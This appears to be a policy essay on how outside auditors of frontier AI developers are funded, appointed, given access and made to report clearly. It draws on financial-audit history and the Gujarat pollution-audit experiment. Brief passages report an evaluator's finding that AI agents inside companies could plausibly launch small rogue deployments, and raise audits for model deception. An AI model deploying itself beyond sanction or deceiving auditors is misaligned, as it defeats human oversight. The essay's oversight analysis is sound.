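METR became the main test of these questions in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

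METR describes itself as a non-profit that relies on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. It cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept significant free computing from AI developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

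Critics object to the evaluators' donors. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on the value of more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz funds. Bass said that the foundation supports most of the network around METR, and that METR is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". Bak-Coleman argues more carefully that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that create evaluators. He says readers would be suspicious if investors in oil companies funded the people who checked those companies.

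The payroll claim contradicts METR's account of its funding, and Bass cites no payment from Anthropic. METR's published list of supporters does not name Good Ventures, but it includes pooled funds and unnamed "others". METR's ban on donations covers AI companies' employees but does not mention their investors. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of METR's budget depends on AI shares. METR could largely settle this part of the dispute by publishing what percentage of its income comes from each large donor and asking those donors to disclose their AI holdings.

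The donors' influence could also bias METR in either direction. Bass argues that METR's funders both profit from Anthropic's success and promote alarm about AI. Funders with Anthropic shares might prefer reassuring reports, while funders worried about catastrophe might prefer frightening ones. A report that criticises a developer is therefore weaker evidence of independence than a critical report would be in finance, where auditors rarely gain from being too harsh.

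METR has nevertheless published conclusions that developers probably did not welcome. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. METR thanked the companies for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. In DeAngelo's terms, these reports show that METR's probability of reporting what it finds is above zero, but nobody outside METR can tell how far above, because they don't know what it found and left out.

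Personal ties are harder for METR to dismiss. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably force METR to withdraw, because they would generally treat auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit as conflicted. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access.

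The comparison with accountants is fair. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audits. One partner had become close friends with a client's finance chief, and another had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. But the SEC's rules mostly disqualify particular relationships, and a firm can often protect its independence by keeping the people concerned off the audit. METR could do the same if enough of its qualified staff had no such ties. The shared building affects everyone at METR, so the simplest remedy would be to move.

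Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test from METR's conflict policy. Staff imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". This resembles the IESBA test for independence in appearance. The weakness is that METR applies the test to itself, and its staff may find their friends more trustworthy than a stranger would.

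Anthropic's other evaluators have conflicts too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Anthropic's models. The forum's letter would exclude an evaluator with significant other business of this kind. By the standards of financial audit, this partnership is a clearer conflict than anything METR's critics have shown about its donors.

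## Appointing and paying the auditor, and securing access

Anthropic chose Accenture and pays for its work, just as most companies choose and pay their financial auditors. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly don't change this arrangement. An audit firm that owns no shares in a client, sells it no consulting and rotates its audit partners on schedule can still want the client to hire it again next year.

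### The price of an honest report

DeAngelo's argument about low opening bids also implies that next year's contract is valuable to the existing auditor. A new auditor would have to spend money learning how the client works, so the existing one can charge somewhat more than its costs before a rival becomes cheaper. It earns that profit for as long as it keeps the client.

Suppose the audit costs the hypothetical auditor $5 million a year, leaving $1 million of profit from its $6 million fee, and the auditor expects to keep the developer for five more years. Ignoring interest, the client is worth $5 million. If an unfavourable report would certainly lose the client, the auditor gives up $5 million by reporting honestly and loses nothing by staying silent unless somebody finds out. If discovery would cost it $40 million in damages and lost clients, the auditor can expect to lose less by staying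 silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. Inspectors on the PCAOB's timetable for small firms would have only a one in twelve chance, about 8%, of reading a particular audit, so they would not deter this auditor by themselves.

The developer can influence its auditor without threatening anyone. Its power is limited, though, because changing auditors also causes problems for the developer. Its staff would have to explain everything again to a newcomer, and outsiders might wonder why the old auditor left. A developer with only three qualified auditors to choose from should also find it harder to shop around than a listed company does. But where no law requires an audit, the developer can make a stronger threat, which is to stop being audited at all.

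### Letting independent directors choose

Finance's partial remedy is the audit committee. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the SEC recommended in 1940 that directors from outside management nominate the auditor. In 1978, the New York Stock Exchange began requiring listed companies to have audit committees. But in many companies, managers still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, and the committee approved their decisions.

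An accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee. Another member, the former British energy minister John Wakeham, also received $6,000 a month from Enron as a consultant.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act dealt with both weaknesses. It had the SEC order stock exchanges to refuse to list any company whose audit committee fails to meet these conditions. The committee must be directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor must report directly to the committee. Committee members must be directors and may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about the accounts.

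The finance chief, whose figures the auditor checks, therefore no longer decides whether to rehire the auditor. This only partly solves the problem, because the company still pays the auditor. The finance staff also work with the auditor every week, so the committee hears about the auditor's performance largely from the people whose work was audited.

A further difficulty with safety audits is that much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the developer's shareholders. In a financial audit, the audit committee works for shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false and therefore benefit from a strict auditor. But if an AI accident caused $1 billion of damage and the developer had to pay only $200 million, even a committee that served its shareholders perfectly would ignore the other $800 million. The board committee in the White House accord has the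 same weakness. A developer could reduce it by giving some seats to directors nominated by outsiders, though shareholders may object.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more drastic change in the Indian state of Gujarat, under which the audited company neither chose nor paid its auditor.

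Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

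But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

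The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, for the audits of 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
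- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect the visits. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19%. A reading slightly below the limit was easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention.

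Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%:

| Share of pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Violations that auditors reported | About 35% | About 86% |

The last row is calculated roughly from the averages, assuming that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. This figure is close to DeAngelo's measure of audit quality, and it more than doubled without any change in the auditors' qualifications.

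Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and again found higher readings at the plants in the new system. The same firms reported more truthfully when somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, surveyors took 2,953 samples at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to pollute less, because the pollution board saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

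The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, and if the fee is too low, the auditor cannot afford to measure anything. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus had its own effect.

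Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, although only 14% belonged there. About three in ten plants in each system filed no audit. Funds raised for the study paid the auditors, so nobody had to persuade the plants to pay for stricter ones.

### What would change with AI

The lesson about incentives should also apply to AI, though the remedy would be harder to copy. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract is in much the same position as a Gujarati auditor.

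The colleges could check an auditor because both measured the same simple quantity against a legal limit. A second AI evaluator can likewise repeat a test, but only on the same model. The hypothetical developer changes its model about every fifteen days, so if the second evaluator arrived ten days after the first, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the model had changed. The developer would therefore have to keep the tested version available, with its original settings.

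Many of the auditor's conclusions would be judgments that nobody could check by taking a second measurement. Two competent people can disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. A bonus for agreeing with a second opinion might teach auditors to guess what the second auditor will say.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms did this work, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, and two had conflicts of interest, a lottery would pick the same firm every year. AI auditing could adopt the central payment and the repeat tests now, but random assignment will achieve little until there are more auditors.

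### Five ways to appoint and pay

The main proposals for AI differ in who chooses the auditor and where the money comes from:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Source of the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | Developer's managers | Developer | The auditor wants to be rehired |
| Board committee appoints | Independent directors | Developer | Directors answer to shareholders |
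| Levy funds a pool | Depends on the pool's rules | All developers | A developer that keeps the choice can still shop around |
| Public body assigns | Public body | Developer or levy | The choice may be slow or political |
| Insurer hires | Insurer | Premiums | The insurer has no stake in losses above its limit |

A licensing scheme can still let developers choose and pay their verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organizations compete to verify AI systems against them. Developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Competition should lower prices and encourage better methods, but verifiers could also win developers' business by being lenient. Gujarat's auditors were licensed, and that did not prevent leniency there.

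A levy could be small. If six developers each had $10 billion in revenue and paid 0.1% of it, they would raise $60 million a year, enough for ten audits at the hypothetical auditor's fee. Each developer would pay $10 million instead of $6 million, and the difference could fund training for new auditors or repeat tests. Brundage and colleagues also think a small levy could support a much larger group of auditors. A levy already funds the PCAOB, but that money pays for inspectors, and listed companies still pay their own auditors.

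An article in Tech Policy Press recommends that an independent non-profit run such a fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That would ease the antitrust worries that arise when competitors pool their money. The AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first, is a precedent. The administrator would also decide who qualifies as an independent assessor, based on the assessor's experience of attacking models and its own security. But pooling the money solves only part of the problem, because a developer that can still pick its assessor from the approved list can pick a lenient one.

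Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators especially worth studying. But an insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $5 billion, so it may take little interest in the catastrophes that worry legislators most. It also has no obvious reason to publish what its auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by business customers in high-stakes industries, but they recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence about how the alternatives work.

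### The clearinghouse proposal

The most complete plan for assigning auditors comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse would be a federal body standing between developers and auditors. The plan has four steps:

1. Congress creates the clearinghouse and gives the government direct oversight of AI audit firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum benchmarks and standards.
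3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, assigns an auditor to each audit.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making them less suitable for neutral technical work. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing and a federal body to oversee them.

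The plan would remove the main incentive in DeAngelo's argument. The hypothetical developer could not dismiss its auditor for an unfavourable report, and auditors could no longer win clients through a reputation for leniency. New auditors could also get work without first persuading a developer to trust them, which matters in a profession this small.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part, because the developers most in need of a strict auditor may never join, and those that do join can leave. Suppose six developers join, their audits cost $36 million a year in total, and the clearinghouse costs another $12 million to run, so each pays $8 million. If three leave, the audits cost $18 million but the running costs stay the same, so each remaining developer pays $10 million and has a reason to leave too.

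Voluntary fees would also make the clearinghouse depend on the companies it is supposed to keep at a distance. If members complained about a tough auditor and hinted that they might leave, the clearinghouse would be in the same position as an audit firm afraid of losing clients. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it would not prevent political capture, in which a government presses the clearinghouse to go easy on a favoured company or make trouble for another. The Federation of American Scientists worries about partisan influence on agencies, and a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to some of it.

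The US nearly tried something similar for credit ratings. Companies that sell bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and those agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never created the board. The Gujarat results suggest that this was a missed opportunity, but the episode shows how hard it is to get such a change through a legislature.

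A compulsory levy with public assignment of auditors looks best for frontier developers in the long term. Until there are enough auditors for that, the clearinghouse could let each developer choose between two, which would allow for differences in expertise but leave less room to shop around.

### When a company refuses access

Even an honest auditor needs to see the evidence. British law gives a company's auditor the right to see its books at any time and to require information from its employees. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on an important point can go to prison for up to two years. American auditors rely more on contracts and professional standards, although SEC rules forbid a company's officers and directors to mislead or pressure an auditor.

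An auditor who cannot get access to check one important item can qualify the opinion, approving the accounts except for the possible effects of that item. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims and gives no opinion. The SEC generally does not accept accounts with either kind of report, so an American company that shuts its auditor out of a warehouse may be unable to meet its legal duty to file. Companies therefore have a strong reason to grant access even where the auditor has no right to it.

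An AI auditor could follow the same practice. If the hypothetical developer withheld the test records for one of its 24 changes, the auditor could qualify its conclusion. If the developer refused access to every unreleased model, the auditor should disclaim any opinion on the company's overall safety. But a disclaimer hurts a developer only if it needs a clean report. In a voluntary evaluation, the developer can accept some bad publicity or choose a different evaluator next time.

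Evaluators have often had little time and limited access. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks and sometimes lasted only days. Developers limited how fast evaluators could query a model, and sometimes updated the model partway through, which made the earlier results useless. The terms were usually in confidential contracts, so readers could not tell what an evaluator had asked for but not received. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI improves on this a little. According to Fortune (2026), it says that developers of models with systemic risks should give external evaluators free access to test them.

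Fear of losing access can influence an evaluator just as fear of losing a fee can. METR takes no payment from developers and reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026, so it can survive without Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access. A legal right of access could remove that pressure, which donations cannot do.

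### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far better access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

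METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

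The public could see only part of the basis for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

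Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to its competitors. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

The access still revealed something outsiders could not have learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

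In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions of the report could compare them.

An earlier METR review had stricter terms but fewer redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication altogether but redacted nothing. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so METR had seen much less that Anthropic might want to protect. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because it will be low if the evaluator has seen very little.

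Financial auditors do not publish their evidence either. Investors accept this partly because PCAOB inspectors can read the auditors' working papers, but no inspectorate can demand METR's evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study and suggests that Congress should subpoena the company to see the full report. It would be better if the evaluator routinely gave a complete copy to a public body that can keep secrets. That body could check that each redaction protects confidential information and does not merely hide a bad result. Illinois missed a chance to do this, since its officials will receive the same redacted copy as everyone else.

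On 15 October, while the study was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had given METR's team workspace and company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported the competing accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

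OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, even though dealing with METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

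The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, including secrets they pass to an evaluator. But if employees cannot tell which answers might get them fired, they will tell the evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator may then never learn what it missed, and so be unable to warn readers about it. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR saw the evidence and could at least report that some of it was missing from the published version.

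A developer and its auditor could avoid much of this by agreeing on the rules before the work starts. The contract could let the auditor choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the interviews, and provide a secure channel for confidential files. The developer could also promise not to punish employees for answering the auditor honestly through that channel. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so legislators who require an audit should write the same protection into the law.

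## Writing an opinion that readers will not misread

An auditor that has seen the evidence and can report it freely may still mislead people who think its opinion covers more than it does. Financial auditors have had this problem since the nineteenth century. Courts and regulators have sometimes told readers to expect less and sometimes made auditors do more.

### The mill and the warehouse

The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill overstated its stock of cotton and yarn for several years, and the company paid dividends out of profits it had not made. Its auditors took the stock figure from a certificate that the manager signed each year, and the balance sheets disclosed that the figure came from him. The auditors could have exposed the fraud from the company's books by adding the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracting what the mill had used or sold.

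When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make the auditors repay the dividends. The Court of Appeal ruled for the auditors in 1896. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Auditors had to use reasonable skill and care, but they did not have to count stock. They could trust an apparently honest manager until something aroused suspicion.

American auditors still worked much the same way in the 1930s. Philip Musica, a convicted swindler who used the name Coster, ran the drug company McKesson & Robbins and reported a large trade in crude drugs stored in Canada. Neither the drugs nor the customers existed. One of his brothers ran a sham agency that supplied the paperwork, and two others worked at the company under false names. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, examined the documents but did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, and the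 profession's rules did not require it to do either. The fraud came out in December 1938, after the company's treasurer grew suspicious. About $19 million of the $87 million of assets in the company's accounts did not exist.

In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers to confirm what they owed, where practicable and reasonable. American auditors thus accepted a duty that an English court had refused to impose 43 years earlier. The SEC went further in its 1940 report on the case, saying the public could expect auditors to detect gross overstatements of assets even when managers conspired to produce them. An AI auditor that reads a developer's test records without repeating any tests relies on paperwork much as Price Waterhouse did.

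### Dividing the gap into three

The lawyer Carl Liggio gave the problem its name in a 1974 article, *The expectation gap*. *The Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1996) says that Liggio compared the performance that accountants and users of accounts each had in mind. In the same year as Liggio's article, the AICPA set up a commission under Manuel Cohen, a former SEC chairman. In its 1978 report, the commission confirmed that the gap existed, found users' expectations generally reasonable, and put most of the responsibility for closing the gap on auditors. A Canadian inquiry, the MacDonald Commission, reached a similar view in 1988. It found that the public knew little about what auditors did but mostly wanted things that auditors could achieve.

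Liggio's definition left out bad auditing. If accountants and investors agreed perfectly about what an audit should involve, and auditors then failed to do it, his gap would be zero. The accounting scholar Brenda Porter dealt with this by comparing what society expects with how well it thinks auditors perform. Porter (1990) developed the idea in a doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, and the version published in 1993 divides the gap into three parts:

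- **Unreasonable expectations:** people want something that auditors cannot do, or could do only at a cost greater than the benefit.
- **Deficient standards:** people want something reasonable, but neither the law nor professional standards require it.
- **Deficient performance:** auditors already have the duty, and people think they carry it out badly.

The McKesson fraud shows how one failure can move between these categories. An investor in 1937 who expected the auditor to look inside the warehouses was reasonable, but the standards did not yet require it. If an auditor had skipped the same visit in 1940, that would have been deficient performance. An investor in either year who expected the auditor to guarantee that no employee had stolen anything was unreasonable.

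Porter tested the scheme with a postal survey in New Zealand in 1989. Respondents included auditors, company officers, bankers, financial analysts and members of the wider public. They considered 30 possible duties and said which ones auditors already had, how well auditors performed those, and which ones auditors should have. Porter then added up the unmet expectations in each category. Unreasonable expectations accounted for 34% of the gap, deficient standards for 50% and deficient performance for 16%.

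On these figures, 66% of the gap would remain even if readers' expectations were all reasonable. Explaining what an audit can achieve helps only with the first part. The second needs new duties, and the third needs inspections and penalties that make auditors carry out the duties they already have. The wrong remedy can do damage. For example, in 1937 the profession could have narrowed the gap by explaining to investors that auditors did not visit warehouses, but Musica could still have reported drugs that did not exist.

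Porter and Catherine Gowthorpe ran a longer survey in Britain and New Zealand in 1999, and Porter and other colleagues returned to both countries in 2008 and still found a gap. In Britain in 1999, unreasonable expectations made up about half of the gap, and deficient performance less than a tenth. These shares depend on which duties the researchers list, so a change in them doesn't necessarily mean that auditors have improved or that the public has become more demanding. Suppose the original gap is worth 100 points, 34 of them from unreasonable expectations, and researchers add some impossible duties that contribute another 32. The unreasonable share rises to 66 ÷ 132, or 50%, even though nobody's expectations have changed. The shares also don't account for how much harm each unmet expectation causes, so they are a poor guide to which part of the gap matters most.

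### Who decides what is unreasonable

Auditors have an interest in calling an expectation unreasonable, because accepting it may mean more work and more lawsuits. Prem Sikka and colleagues argued in 1992 that the profession favoured educating the public because it wanted to narrow the gap "on its own terms". In 1993, Gloeck and de Jager summarised the profession's plea as "don't expect too much (but of course pay us well!)". Pierce and Kilcommins, who quote both, think these critics have a point but overlook the expectations that really are unreasonable.

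The history of fraud detection supports the profession's critics. Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing*, a British textbook from 1892, listed detecting fraud first among the purposes of an audit. By 1951, American standards stated that an ordinary audit was not designed to uncover embezzlement and could not be relied on to do so. In 1988, after more scandals and pressure from Congress, the AICPA told auditors to plan their work to have reasonable assurance of detecting material fraud. The public had wanted much the same thing throughout, while auditors' view of what an audit could do changed more and tended to expand after a scandal.

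Some limits are real, however. An auditor who can afford to check only a sample cannot promise that the transactions outside it are honest. A fair test of a claimed limit is whether any competent person could do the work at an acceptable price. McKesson's auditors could easily have visited its warehouses at such a price. Auditors know the costs best but do not bear most of the losses, so people outside the profession should apply this test, or at least share in applying it.

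For AI, the answers will also go out of date quickly. An evaluator might reasonably say in 2026 that it cannot verify every computing job inside a company. If better monitoring tools make such checks possible in 2028, a standard that still excuses auditors from doing them will be deficient. Those who write AI audit rules should date any list of things auditors cannot do and review it regularly.

### Longer reports and better-taught readers

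The short standard opinion was so familiar by the 1970s that the Cohen Commission thought people treated it as a symbol and no longer read the words. American auditors adopted a longer version in 1988, and British auditors followed in 1993. The longer version explained that managers prepare the accounts, that auditors test only part of the evidence, and that an audit gives reasonable assurance.

David Hatherly, John Innes and Tom Brown tested this kind of wording on MBA students in *The Expanded Audit Report* (1991). The longer report, which was meant to explain the limits of an audit, changed how the students understood the points it covered. But they also became more confident about matters it did not address, such as whether the company was free of fraud. The researchers called this a halo effect.

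Many readers don't get as far as the explanation. For *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (2011), Glen Gray and colleagues held focus groups with finance chiefs, auditors, bankers, analysts and private investors. Users valued the audit but mostly checked only whether the opinion was clean. Better wording later in the report doesn't help readers who stop after the first paragraph.

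Regulators next tried to make each report different. Since 2016, international standards have required auditors of listed companies to describe the issues that took most of their attention, called key audit matters, and how they dealt with them. For example, an auditor might explain that a company's profit depends on an optimistic estimate of what a factory is worth. Britain introduced a similar rule in 2013, and the United States began phasing in its own version, critical audit matters, in 2019.

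Experiments suggest that people notice these passages without always understanding them:

| Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) | Non-professional investors were more likely to change an investment decision when the auditor raised a concern than when managers disclosed the same information in a footnote. The effect shrank when the auditor also explained how it had resolved the issue. |
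| Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) | Eye-tracking equipment showed readers going sooner to the parts of the accounts that the auditor mentioned. With several matters listed, they paid less attention to everything else. |
| Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2020) | The content of a key audit matter affected professional investors' view of a company, but had no such effect on non-professionals. |

Real investors reacted even less. In *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson (2023) found no sign that the British reports gave the market significant new information. Companies had already disclosed most of the risks elsewhere. An AI auditor's report might be more informative, because developers disclose much less. But the eye-tracking result suggests that a report that discusses bioweapons at length could lead readers to assume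 that the auditor had no worries about cyberattacks, when it may not have examined them.

Teaching readers works better, at least when they are students taking a course. Pierce and Kilcommins gave a questionnaire to five groups of business students in Ireland at the start of an academic year and again near the end, and collected 818 responses. It covered auditors' duties, their ethical and legal framework, their liability and the meaning of their reports. Only students who had taken an auditing course or module misunderstood significantly less in all four areas by the second survey.

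The students may have been repeating what they had just learned, and because the questions were about existing rules, the results cannot show whether those rules were adequate. More importantly, hardly anyone who relies on an AI certificate will take a course first. A hospital manager may spend two minutes on it, so the wording has to be clear to someone who has no training and reads only the top.

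### New rules on fraud and going concern

The IAASB has since revised its standards on the two subjects where readers most often feel let down. Both revisions apply to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so most of the first reports under them will appear in early 2028. Audits of American public companies follow the PCAOB's separate standards.

One is about going concern, the assumption that a company will be able to stay in business. Until now, a clean opinion has usually dealt with it through standard descriptions of duties, and readers have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the auditor had no serious doubts. FutureLearn's *Performance gap*, from a course on auditing, gives as its example of a deficient standard one that does not require auditors to report such doubts. Under the revised standard, every report must have a section stating whether the auditor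 has identified a material uncertainty about the company's survival. If the auditor agrees that managers were right to prepare the accounts on a going-concern basis, it must also say so and add that this does not guarantee survival.

Auditors will also have to evaluate managers' assessment in every audit, and the assessment must cover at least twelve months from the date the company approves its accounts. The old period ran from the date of the accounts, which could be several months earlier. If a listed company came close to having a material uncertainty and its managers made significant judgements to conclude that it had none, the auditor must explain how it evaluated those judgements.

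Under the revised fraud standard, an auditor must still seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. But the standard now states that duty before discussing the limits of an audit, requires auditors to consider fraud throughout their work, and explains more fully what they must do if they find or suspect it. Auditors of listed companies must also consider fraud risks when choosing key audit matters, and make clear to readers which of those matters relate to fraud.

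These changes mostly improve standards, but they also add some explanation for readers. The statement on going concern is the part most worth copying, because the auditor must now state explicitly, and answer for, what readers previously had to infer from silence. An auditor of AI systems could likewise state whether it looked for evidence of deception and what it found, even if it found nothing.

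### Four things a reader might expect of an AI certificate

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Misread certificates are one way this could happen. Porter's test helps to separate what auditors should explain from what they should be made to do:

| What a reader may expect | Porter's category in December 2026 | Remedy |
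|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | Unreasonable expectation | State plainly that the auditor gives no such opinion |
| The auditor tested the model properly for a named danger | Deficient standards | Agree how to run each test and report its conditions |
| The company follows its own rules | Deficient performance, where auditors have the duty and do it badly | Inspect the auditors |
| The auditor would have found dangerous concealment | Part unreasonable expectation, part deficient standards | Require a search, and a statement of what it could miss |

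Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe in general, because auditors lack agreed criteria for it. They can make narrower statements, and deeper access makes those statements stronger. In its June progress report, METR (2026) told supporters that its broad, deep work inside four AI companies had let it bound one kind of risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. Some expectations of auditors that now look unreasonable may become ordinary duties once evaluators have that access everywhere.

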